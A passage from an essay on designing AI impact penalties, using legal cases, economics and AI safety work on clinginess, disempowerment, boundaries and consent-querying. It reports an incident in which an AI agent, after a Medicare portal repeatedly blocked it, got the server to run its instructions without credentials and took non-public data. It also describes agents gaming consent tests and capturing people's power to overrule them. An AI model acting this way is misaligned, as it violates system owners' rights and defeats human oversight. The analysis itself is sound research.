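One of the best-known examples is *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, which the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided in 1891. Shipowners had formed an association to raise their profits. They gave a 5% rebate to customers who shipped only with members, and forbade their agents to deal with anyone else. When the excluded Mogul company sent ships to pick up cargo, the association sent more ships and undercut it. Mogul sued for its losses and failed. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen had listed what a trader may not do to a competitor, including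 fraud, intimidation and deliberately getting others to break their contracts. The association had done none of these things, and he described its conduct as a war of competition fought "to the bitter end" in the interest of its own trade.

Four years later, *Bradford v Pickles* (1895) tested the rule against a defendant whose motives looked much worse. The town of Bradford got its water from springs fed by seepage through Pickles's land, further up the hill. Pickles began to dig a shaft and a tunnel, which discoloured the water and threatened to reduce the supply permanently. He said he was draining beds of stone that he hoped to work. The judges concluded that he really wanted to make the town buy him out, but they allowed him to go on digging.

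In an earlier case, the House of Lords had held that a landowner may take water seeping underground through his own land, even if a neighbour has used it for more than sixty years. Bradford therefore had no right to the water before it reached the springs. Lord Halsbury said that a motive, good or bad, could not change whether an act was lawful. Lord Macnaghten allowed that Pickles might be "churlish, selfish, and grasping", but held that his motive could not make the damage a legal injury.

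This makes a designer's task easier in one respect, because an agent that applied the same rule would need to know who was entitled to the water but not Pickles's motive. It also partly answers the earlier question about a trader who undercuts a rival out of spite. In English law, at least, the trader's spite alone doesn't give the rival a right to the customers.

In *JSC BTA Bank v Khrapunov*, Sumption and Lloyd-Jones (2018) restated the modern rule for the UK Supreme Court. Apart from contracts, people generally have no duty to avoid causing others financial loss unless the loss follows from injury to a person or property. A wider duty would interfere with ordinary competition, in which one business often gains at another's expense. The exceptions include deceit, intimidation and procuring a breach of contract. Motive matters in one case, which the judges called anomalous. If several people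 act together mainly to injure someone, the victim can sue even though each of them could lawfully have done the same thing alone.

They also mention a pizza company that takes customers from its competitors by telling its drivers to speed and jump red lights. The drivers break the law, but the competitors' losses are incidental to the offence, so the company isn't using unlawful means against the competitors. A penalty on wrongful setbacks would therefore have to depend on whose rights the conduct violated, and couldn't count every loss that followed from the illegal driving.

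The law is an imperfect guide to which losses are innocent. Most of the judges in *Mogul* thought the association's members could not have enforced their agreement against one another, even though outsiders could not sue. A similar cartel today would probably breach the Competition Act 1998. Existing rules may also be unfair. The Victorian Web page attributes to Mill the idea that people who suffer under one set of property or contract rules can claim that the rules themselves harm them, since society could have chosen others. So the law is good evidence that some losses should go unpunished, but an agent that relied on it completely would also adopt its mistakes.

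### Losses that pass through prices

Economists make a similar distinction. A *technological externality* affects people directly, as when factory smoke dirties a neighbour's washing. A *pecuniary externality* affects them only by changing a price. Suppose an agent buys so much timber for its client that the price rises from 100 to 101 a tonne, while everyone else goes on trading 1,000 tonnes. The other buyers lose 1,000 in total and the sellers gain it, whereas nobody receives the value of washing ruined by smoke.

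In the standard model of competitive markets without technological externalities, the outcome is *efficient*, meaning no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. Such a market adjusts to what people want and what things cost through price changes. Efficiency is therefore a reason to charge the factory for its smoke, but not to charge the timber buyer for raising the price. A penalty on every setback would charge both, and it would count the other buyers' loss of 1,000 but not the sellers' gain.

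This result assumes *complete markets*, in which people can trade in advance everything that matters to them, including insurance against any misfortune. Real markets are incomplete. A weaver generally can't insure himself against the invention of a machine that halves the price of cloth, so he may lose his income and have no way to replace it.

A hurried sale of shares can do similar damage. Suppose an agent sells a fund's shares so fast that the price falls by 1, and other holders have to sell 1,000 shares at the lower price. They lose 1,000 and the buyers gain 1,000. But one of those sellers had borrowed against its shares, and the lender now demands repayment. The borrower has to break up a business that was worth 400 more as a going concern than in parts. No one gains that 400, and a penalty that ignored every loss passed on through prices would miss it.

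Prices are also an unreliable guide to which losses are innocent. Theft also moves money from one person to another, so competition can't be innocent just because its gains and losses cancel out. The law doesn't follow the economists' distinction either. Pickles's tunnel diverted Bradford's water directly, without changing any price, and the court allowed it. If somebody burns down a sawmill, many builders will lose only through the higher price of timber, but the fire is still a crime. The economic argument shows that efficiency doesn't require a charge for some losses, but it relies on setting one person's gain against another's loss, which counterfactual harm was supposed to avoid.

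### When the good effects disappear too

A penalty on side effects can prevent welcome ones. Unlike AUP, a setback penalty doesn't penalize gains, but it can still prevent gains that also involve a loss to someone.

Suppose an agent plans bus routes and its reward is the bus company's profit. A new route would add 10 to the profit, give passengers shorter journeys worth 500 to them, and cost local taxi drivers 30. If λ is 1, the penalised reward is 10 − 30, or −20, so the agent keeps the old route. The formula doesn't include the passengers' 500, which is a side effect the designer didn't ask for.

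Any λ below 1/3 would allow the new route, but the same weight applies to every other loss. Suppose the agent could also add 10 to the profit by puncturing the taxis' tyres, which would cost the drivers 15. Only a λ above 2/3 would prevent this. No single weight allows the new route and rules out the punctures, because the innocent loss is twice as large as the wrongful one.

A small penalty weight also gives less protection when the task reward is wrong. If a faulty reward overstates the company's gain tenfold, the agent will accept ten times as much harm for the same real gain.

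The designer could instead add the passengers' gain of 500 to the reward. The agent would then choose the new route, but it would also favour any plan that took something from the taxi drivers and gave the passengers slightly more. Counting losses for more than gains would make this less common, but the agent still wouldn't distinguish between a taxi driver losing customers and losing his tyres.

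### The clingy agent

An agent penalized for every setback to people's interests has a reason to interfere with other people, as the agent that took the sushi off the belt did. Suppose someone asks her assistant to send a letter ending a relationship, and her partner will be badly hurt. If the penalty compares the partner's situation with what it was at the start of the day, the assistant gets more reward by losing the letter. If she decides to deliver it herself, the assistant gets more reward by getting in her way. Either way, it would be interfering with her freedom to end a relationship, which *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives as an example of a freedom to hurt others that is vital to an autonomous life.

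Turner called this problem *clinginess* and tried to solve it in an early post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. The post is about a penalty based on *whitelisting*, which means listing the kinds of change an agent is allowed to make. He thought the problem arises partly because the penalty treats people as objects instead of as agents who make their own choices. The natural solution is to penalize the agent only for losses it causes itself, and Turner looked for a rule that would identify those losses.

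Comparing the agent's plan with doing nothing can penalize the agent for other people's decisions, because people react to what the agent does. Suppose the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so the breakage counts against the agent. Turner next tried a comparison in which the agent does nothing and the person behaves as if the agent had carried out its plan. This fails too if the person could only reach the vase after the agent had moved it. In the comparison, the person tries to break the vase but can't reach it, so the breakage still counts against the agent.

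Turner's final version runs two simulations for each step of the plan. In one, the agent stops after that step, and in the other it stops just before. The penalty counts an effect if it appears only in the first simulation and also occurs, at the same moment, when the agent carries out the whole plan. The second condition lets an agent push a vase off a table and catch it without being penalized for a breakage that never happens. Turner concluded that this rule penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for other people's, provided that the agent can predict both perfectly.

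But if the agent isn't penalised for what people do, it can get them to do its damage for it. Turner asked how a rule free of value judgements could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action merely precedes the person's free decision to break it. He had no answer, and he became more pessimistic about finding a neat solution. One commenter doubted that penalising the agent for people's reactions would lead it to immobilise them, since that would itself be a very large effect, and suggested that the penalty might just discourage undue influence. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset it.

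Lawyers distinguish these cases using the kind of judgement that Turner hoped to avoid. The law treats intimidation and procuring a breach of contract as wrongs, but usually not ordinary persuasion. Mill thought that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it, though he was less sure when the adviser profits from the advice. That doubt would apply to much commercial software. So when other people's choices are involved, even the rule "count only the losses you cause" needs some account of which influences are legitimate.

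A designer could also require human approval for large effects. In the discussion of *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, the commenter thought whitelisting would work better if the agent could ask a human about changes not on the list, and Turner agreed that this would make an overcautious agent relatively harmless. If the roofing agent has to ask before it causes any loss above 40, it can bid for the contract once its owner agrees, instead of giving up.

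But the owner is the one who gains from the bid. If the agent asked the runner-up instead, the runner-up would presumably refuse, and no firm could compete without its competitors' permission. An independent approver might do better, but the bid and the bribe both cause a loss of 50, so the approver would need to consider something other than the loss to allow one and forbid the other. No one would review the smaller losses either, so an agent that could spread a loss of 200 over ten actions, with a loss of 20 from each, would never have to ask. Turner was more worried about an intelligent agent that found such technicalities than about one that was too cautious.

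## What does a penalty on wrongful setbacks alone miss?

A penalty that counted only wrongful setbacks would let the roofing firm bid, let the assistant tell the truth about the builder and let the climber take her trip. It would also permit every other lawful loss, however large. Suppose the bakery's agent learns to bake so cheaply that 400 other bakeries close, and each owner loses 100. The owners lose 40,000 in total, but none of them had a right to keep their customers, so the penalty is 0 at every value of λ. The agent could then lawfully buy the empty shops and the mill, unless a competition authority objected.

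Mill's defence of the losses competition causes depends on the gains reaching people in general, and some researchers think AI could prevent that.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some governments that depend on oil revenue. Automated weapons may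 also carry out an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse.

Competition pushes everyone in this direction, since a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen while every AI system does exactly what its goal specifies.

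This is a serious problem for a penalty on wrongful setbacks, because most of the steps violate nobody's rights. A clerk has no right to keep a job that software can do for less, and a tenant has no right to land that somebody else will pay more for. Each agent's penalty for such steps is 0, so the total is also 0.

A penalty on every setback would do better, but it could still undercount the harm. Suppose a clerk's job is worth 40 to her. If her employer's agent keeps her on, there is a 90% chance that a competitor with cheaper software takes the business and she loses the job anyway. The expected counterfactual harm of replacing her is then 10% of 40, or 4. If every firm's agent faces the same odds and replaces its clerk, each clerk loses 40 but each agent is penalized for only 4. The two fires in Wisconsin raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The penalty may also miss relative disempowerment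 entirely if the baseline is a person's earlier condition and she ends up with more money. AUP would at least penalize an agent for gaining power lawfully, which is useful here even though it looked like a defect in the baker example.

The threat may be less general than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Davidson (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and if it doesn't, governments can tax the wages. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power, provided their AI systems are truthful and do what they want, because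 these people would know what was coming and be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He then tried to make the best opposing case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete, and customers gain an edge by using AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify using these systems, and anyone who refuses ends up with a smaller share of the economy.

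Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that *everybody* would lose power, but he agrees that markets could gradually disempower everyone except the owners of capital and the people who control AI, without anybody seeking power illegitimately. A penalty on wrongful setbacks would then be 0, even though the loss would be enormous for someone who owns no capital.

A defender of the penalty could say that these losses are a matter for governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the objection that its proposed corporate form for such agents would speed up disempowerment by saying that the safeguards against some kinds of it "will be political". If a legislature gives displaced clerks a right to compensation, withholding it becomes a wrong, and the penalty can count it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives some grounds for hope.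 He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually organise against changes that threaten them.

Politics seems the right place to decide most of these questions, since few people would want a purchasing agent to decide how many bakeries a town needs. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people rely on the state to replace their lost wages, they will depend more on the government while it depends less on them. Legislators would then have the least reason to make it wrongful to cause these losses just when the losses were largest.

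### The stranger in your bed

The penalty also misses wrongs that leave nobody worse off. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, using burglary keys that don't damage the lock, and napping in your bed. He brings clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. You are no worse off, but he has clearly wronged you. The penalty for the nap is 0, as it was for reading the rival's order book.

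In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) asks whether people's interests can explain why such acts are wrong. If they can, a designer might make the penalty count the nap by measuring the right interest.

The philosopher David Owens thinks people have an interest in its being *wrong* for others to do certain things without their consent, separate from any interest in whether those things happen. Healey objects that this interest doesn't explain why doing them is wrong. Suppose Sally claims that a man wrongs somebody on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing. We would want to know how the singing could make that person's life worse. Sally hasn't explained that, and Healey thinks Owens's account has the same gap.

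Owens's proposal also tends to double the number of wrongs. A surgeon who operates without consent would wrong the patient twice, by setting back his interest in consent and his interest in control over his own body. A penalty that included both interests would count both setbacks. Healey adds the case of a patient who gives free and informed consent to an operation but never intends it to go ahead. On Owens's view, the patient could complain that the surgeon had wronged him, which Healey thinks is plainly a mistake.

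A more familiar candidate is an interest in controlling one's home, which Cohen used to deal with harmless trespass. Healey has some sympathy for this idea, but he suspects that we are sure the nap is wrong before we find any interest it sets back, and that we would stay sure if we found none.

He suggests that interests matter at an earlier stage. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed whenever they liked, because you have interests in privacy and autonomy. You are therefore entitled to expect strangers to stay out, and a stranger who comes in wrongs you even if that visit sets back none of your interests.

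This seems the best of the three explanations, but it fits poorly with an impact penalty. Although interests help to justify the rule, breaking it may cause no loss to multiply by λ, so the designer would have to penalize the violation itself.

A penalty that counts only losses can also reward stealth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you come home and find the stranger, and the fright would count as a loss of 500. The expected loss is 5. If he reads your calendar first and cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 0.5, even though reading your calendar is a second intrusion.

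### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent entered an Australian government system in a way that resembles Ripstein's nap. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

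OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data or kept a way to get back in. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process claims and payments. In September, the government also knew of no access to personal data and no wider breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government later published its review's recommendations but not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't fully check these assurances.

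On the available evidence, no patient lost anything, so a penalty on setbacks to patients would have been 0. Almost three months after the intrusion, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, about it. The agency's analysts then worked overnight to investigate, and the agency took the portal offline. A penalty that included the work and disruption of responding would have been lower if nobody had ever found out about the intrusion.

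A list of legal rights may not have helped. A press report carried by HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that no crime occurred. But if the report is right about the law, a penalty that counted only violations of legal rights would have missed both the wrong and the loss. Diario TI reports that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests before the agent found another way in. Those refusals showed more clearly than the losses or the law that the agent was not allowed in.

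### Must an impact penalty be free of values?

Designers wanted impact penalties partly as a safeguard in case they specified the wrong values. In an early list of requirements, Turner therefore asked for a measure to be *value-agnostic*, meaning that an agent could calculate it without complicated information about human goals. If the penalty relies on the same account of human values as the task reward, one mistake can make both wrong. Suppose each is badly wrong in one project in ten. Both fail in one project in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but in one in ten if their mistakes are the same, in which case the penalty adds no protection.

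Turner also argued that a reliable measure of bad change would already solve most of the problem, because designers could build an agent that minimised it. He no longer endorses his list as a way to grade impact measures, but the point about shared mistakes doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

A critic in the discussion that followed doubted that anyone could meet the requirement, arguing that either impact depends on human values, or a limit on it will fail to prevent some catastrophe, or the limit will prevent the AI from doing anything useful. A limit of the last kind is easy to construct, since a large flat penalty on everything except inaction refers to no values and keeps the agent idle. The critic's example of a missed catastrophe was a program that beats people at Go. Such a program changes very little in the physical world, but building one would have been a disaster if people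 had cared enough about remaining the best players.

Turner complained that this criticism seemed impossible to falsify, and asked for an example of a terrible outcome that was low in impact. Another participant described one that looks a lot like gradual disempowerment, in which AI changes the world faster and faster, people understand less and less of it, and they rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer choose their own future. The participant asked in what sense this would involve more impact than the help people want from AI. Turner answered that a limit on each agent would at least slow the process.

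Krakovna suspected that no measure could be both useful and truly value-agnostic. Almost any action rearranges air molecules and gives off heat, and a measure with no information about what people care about may count mostly effects like these. But she didn't think being value-agnostic was important in itself, as long as designing an impact measure was easier than learning human values in general. She mentioned a method that infers what to leave alone from the state of the world when the agent arrives, with no further human input. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk around it.

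A theory of rights passes this test in some cases. An agent can leave the notebooks in the storeroom alone if it knows they belong to somebody else, but it would have to understand their owner's plans to measure the loss of them. A record of who owns each box or account, and who may open it, is much simpler than a description of what everyone wants, and it would also cover the order book and the nap.

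But a penalty on wrongful setbacks needs more than such a record. It has to measure the loss, which raises the same difficulty as the notebooks, and under Feinberg's conditions it also depends on whether the agent had a justification or an excuse. To judge whether Joe killed Nancy in self-defence, or whether one trader's interest in competing outranks another's interest in keeping her shop, a designer needs much of the moral knowledge needed to write a correct task reward. This part of the penalty probably fails Krakovna's test, and it also brings back the shared mistakes that worried Turner. A designer who never thought of the neighbours' sleep when writing the reward may not think of it when listing rights.

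A penalty that requires both a loss and a wrong can also miss more cases, because the agent may fail to recognise either one. If it recognises the loss in 90% of serious cases and the wrong in 90%, and the errors are independent, the penalty will apply in only 81% of them. Overlooking a wrong can also reduce the penalty more than underestimating a loss does. An agent that underestimates a loss of 100 by half is still penalised for 50, but an agent that overlooks the right involved is not penalised at all.

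### Manufactured consent

The agent can also remove the penalty by getting the person it would harm to agree. Suppose the bakery's agent can earn 120 by selling a café's confidential order history to the café's competitors, which would cost the café 100. With a λ of 2, selling it without permission scores 120 − 200, or −80. If the café's owner consents, the sale violates no right and scores the full 120. A plain explanation might persuade the owner 5% of the time, so asking her that way scores 6 on average. If the agent buries the request in a page of new terms and sends it during the morning rush, she might click "agree" 60% of the time, which raises the average to 72. A higher λ makes no difference, because the agent drops the plan whenever she refuses.

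Under a penalty on every setback, the sale scores −80 whether or not she agrees, so the agent has no reason to trick her into agreeing. The drawback, as with the climber, is that her informed agreement doesn't change the score either.

A click on a page nobody has read isn't valid consent, so the sale is still wrongful. But the agent is trained on whatever test of consent the designer managed to write. If the test is a signature, the agent learns to get signatures. If the test is evidence that the owner understood, the agent learns to produce that evidence, whether or not she understood. The agent would have the same incentive if a trained model judged consent.

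More capable systems could do this without lying. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than recommendation algorithms already do. Davidson thinks there is a counter-pressure, because people who fall for this will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. He doesn't claim this settles the matter, and even if he is right, the correction would come too late for the café's owner.

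Manipulation may happen even without a particular request. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study of patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests that teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output expresses values that those people wouldn't have expressed by themselves. If an assistant has spent a year shaping what somebody wants, her agreement is partly a result of that influence.

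*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a constraint on human welfare may still find it rational to capture people's power to overrule it, because a welfare measure penalizes the capture itself very little. People whose agent had quietly taken over their ability to say no might still be healthy and well off. A penalty on setbacks would register a loss only if it counted that ability as an interest.

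A designer could adopt a stricter rule and count consent only if the person would have given it before the agent said anything. The café's owner wouldn't have agreed to the sale, so the agent would gain nothing from its trick with the new terms. But many patients agree to an operation only after a surgeon has explained what will happen without it, and this rule would ignore their consent too. To allow the surgeon's explanation but not the agent's page of terms, the designer needs to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which can't be done by measuring the size of the loss.

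## Can the elements of wrongfulness be written as formulas?

A designer who doesn't want a person to judge each case needs a formula for each of Feinberg's conditions. Counterfactual harm already provides one for two of them, that A acts and that the act sets back B's interest. Beckers and colleagues offer an alternative that uses contrastive causation and default utility. The other three conditions are that A violates B's right, that A is at fault, and that A has no justification or excuse. Researchers have written formulas for parts of each, though few of them were designing an impact penalty.

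### Rights as permissions

Computers already keep a simple record of rights. A *permission list* has entries such as "the bakery's agent may not read the rival's order book", each naming a user, a thing and an operation. An action violates a right if it includes an operation that the list forbids. This rule classifies the bakery's four options correctly. The agent doesn't have permission to change the ordering account or read the order book, so disabling the account and reading the book are both violations. Winning customers and buying flour require no permission from the rival. The check is quick and doesn't depend on the rival's losses.

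*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of related proposals, includes Mark Miller's work on computer security, which aims to ensure that a program can read or change something only if it should have that permission. The hard part is deciding which permissions it should have. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the server carried out the agent's instructions without a password, so a list of what the server actually allowed would have shown no violation. Nobody lists the neighbours' sleep or an unlabelled box of notebooks either. An agent that may touch anything not on the list can throw the notebooks away, but limiting it to what is on the list would rule out most harmless actions, such as moving a chair.

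### Capability thresholds

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from what people need instead of what they own. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. For each person, the model contains:

- **Q**, the ways of living open to that person, given their resources, their abilities and the society around them;
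- **θ**, the minimum level of each basic capability, for which London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten, including life, bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment;
- **Q\***, the ways of living in Q that reach every minimum;
- **v**, a list of scores for how well a way of living serves each of the person's considered goals;
- **M**, the ways of living in Q that no other option beats, where one option beats another if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

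If Q′ and Q\*′ are the same sets after somebody, or some AI system, has affected the person, then the interaction is permissible only if:

- **Condition 1.** Q\*′ is not empty, assuming that Q\* was not empty before.
- **Condition 2.** For every option b in M, there is an option b′ in Q′ that scores at least as well as b on every goal.

Suppose a woman's goals are her work and her family, and her two best options score (8, 2) and (5, 6) on them. An AI system takes away the first option and opens up a new one that scores (7, 9). Her highest total rises from 11 to 16, but Condition 2 fails because no option now gives her an 8 for work. The model therefore treats a person's interests separately, as Perry wanted, so a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in another.

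Both conditions are necessary for an interaction to be permissible, but neither is sufficient. Reading the rival's order book takes away none of the rival's options, so it passes both, and the formulas leave open whether it was wrong. Honest competition is a harder case. Suppose the rival's owner wants above all to run her family's bakery, and competition closes it. In this model, an interaction is anything that changes a person's resources, abilities or social conditions, so the closure violates Condition 2 just as arson would.

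Exploitation shows a different limit. Somebody in need may accept an unfair deal freely and with full information, and the offer gives them an option they didn't have before. London and Heidari count this as a wrong by holding that the minimum for affiliation requires being treated as a moral equal, which includes being offered fair terms. That may be right, but then somebody has to decide whether the terms were fair before applying Condition 1.

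London and Heidari warn against using their model to automate compliance, which they expect to raise serious ethical and technical problems. They wrote it to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. An impact penalty would be this kind of automation, and to apply Condition 2, its designer would need to know every affected person's considered goals. Condition 1 is more realistic to borrow, because a designer could set minimums for health and income without knowing anybody's plans. An action that pushed a clerk into destitution would then count even though she had no legal right to her job.

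### Boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wants something more objective than goals or thresholds. He defines a *boundary* as an approximate causal separation between two regions, not just any constraint or social norm. His examples, quoted in the compilation, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border.

The mathematical idea behind this is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* introduces the idea with two chains of events, one in which a human influences their own next state and one in which the environment does the same, with a boundary in between. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses an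 approximate version that has a direction and changes over time. A person's boundary then has a passive part, such as the eyes and ears, through which the world affects them, and an active part, such as the hands and voice, through which they affect the world. His measure of leakage into the person adds up, over time, the quantity

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

V is the person's inside, A and P are the active and passive parts of the boundary, E is the environment, and the primes mark the next moment. The expression measures leakage in bits, as the amount that knowing E improves a prediction of V′ and A′ for someone who already knows V, A and P. The leakage is 0 if everything from outside comes in through the eyes, ears and other passive parts. A bullet raises the leakage because it gets in without going through them.

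Critch thinks researchers who aim to minimise side effects could often state that aim more precisely as respect for boundaries. On his view, an agent does enough when it keeps some living or life-supporting system working, and it often does too much when it breaks into another one. This would suit a designer who wants a penalty that assumes few values, since outsiders can usually locate a fence or firewall without knowing what anybody wants. It would also distinguish sabotage from competition, which leaves a rival's premises and accounts intact.

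Critch's example of an electrician shows how boundaries could limit a task. An electrician may affect your home only through the repairs you agreed to. He may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. If he rigs your thermostat to send emails from your account, he has done wrong even though he touched only electrical equipment. Critch calls this *scoped consequentialism*. The electrician has a goal and a scope that limits how he may pursue that goal and even what he is supposed to think about. The scope is approximate. If he overhears you discussing a television series and makes a joke, he has strayed outside it, but nobody would complain to his employer.

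In the discussion under the compilation, a critic pointed out that surgeons rightly cut through their patients' skin. The compiler replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. That seems correct, but the scalpel crosses the same boundary with or without consent, so measuring leakage doesn't distinguish an operation from a stabbing, and consent has to be defined separately.

The critic's other example is harder to answer. Suppose AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it, and then stop maintaining the machines that keep everybody alive. Everyone dies, even though the systems have crossed no one's boundary. The compiler suggested that withdrawing support would be a kind of theft if the systems had promised it. But that makes the wrong a broken promise, so it doesn't explain what is wrong when the systems never promised anything. The critic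 also mentioned killing Hitler in 1940. The compiler wondered whether the theory might have to minimise the total number of violations, disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, and left the matter open.

Leakage can also miss manipulation, because a lie reaches a person through the senses, and a completely successful deception can have a leakage of 0. Harm that starts inside a person is another gap. The researcher known as davidad, who wants to use boundaries as a core safety requirement, accepts that they could cover deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops within the person's blanket. This is less of a defect for an impact penalty, since the agent didn't cause the cancer.

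### Asking permission

An agent that needs consent can ask for it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of an agent's world into those the agent knows it may change (*free*), those it knows it may not change (*locked*), and those it is unsure about (*unknown*). The agent treats unknown features as locked until its user says it may change them. A *safely optimal* plan is the best plan that changes no locked or unknown features.

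In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes, which may have something fragile inside. Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could change its plan. It never asks about a third box and another door, because no best plan would involve them, whatever the user said.

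Suppose the robot may interrupt its user only once, with a question about k features. It picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the set of features in the question, q′ is any question of the same size, and c is the set of features that the user would allow the robot to change. The function u(q, c) gives the value of the robot's best safe plan after the user answers.

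Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carpet route is worth 10, a route that moves a box is worth 7, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 4. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed it to move the box but not to cross the carpet. It then gets 4 when asking about the box would have given it 7, a regret of 3. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the carpet. It then gets 4 when asking about the carpet would have given it 10, a regret of 6. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

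Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets in random places. It matched the questions that an exhaustive search found, and it scaled much better as the questions got longer. If the robot chooses its question carelessly to save time, it may waste the user's attention, but it still won't change anything without permission. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers agents that start without a safe plan. The agent asks the user about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

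As a formula for consent, this method is incomplete because the agent asks only its user. If the carpet belongs to a neighbour, the user's permission doesn't settle whether the robot may dirty it. The mathematics would allow the agent to ask the neighbour instead, but the designer would first have to record which features belong to whom. Changing some features, such as the rival's sales, should also need nobody's permission. So the method needs an account of rights before it can deal with consent.

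The agent also takes every answer at face value, so a "yes" from a user who misunderstood the question still frees the feature. Real permission is also often conditional. Zhang and colleagues consider one kind of condition, where the robot may open a door provided that it closes it before the end. Each extra kind of condition adds more possible questions.

### Negligence

Feinberg's condition of fault covers intention, recklessness and negligence, and negligence has the simplest formula. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide a case about a barge that had broken loose. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

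B < P · L

Suppose the bakery's agent could pay 40 to have a flour delivery tested for traces of nuts. Without the test, there is a 0.1 chance that a customer suffers a loss of 500. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the cost of the test, so omitting it is negligent. If the test cost 60, omitting it would not be negligent. The comparison should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If a test costing 40 caught only 60% of contaminated deliveries, it would prevent an expected loss of 30, and the agent could skip it without negligence.

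The Hand formula is easy to compute once someone has supplied its three numbers, but it gives absurd results when people don't owe each other a duty of care. Suppose the bakery could earn an extra 40 by cutting its prices, which would certainly cost the rival 100. Keeping prices up would be a precaution that costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100, so the formula would make honest competition negligent. Courts avoid this by also asking whether the defendant owed the other party a duty of care. The formula therefore can't replace an account of rights.

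It also matters whose probability goes into P. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who thinks a drug harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In both cases, we should use the estimate the person ought to have had rather than his own.

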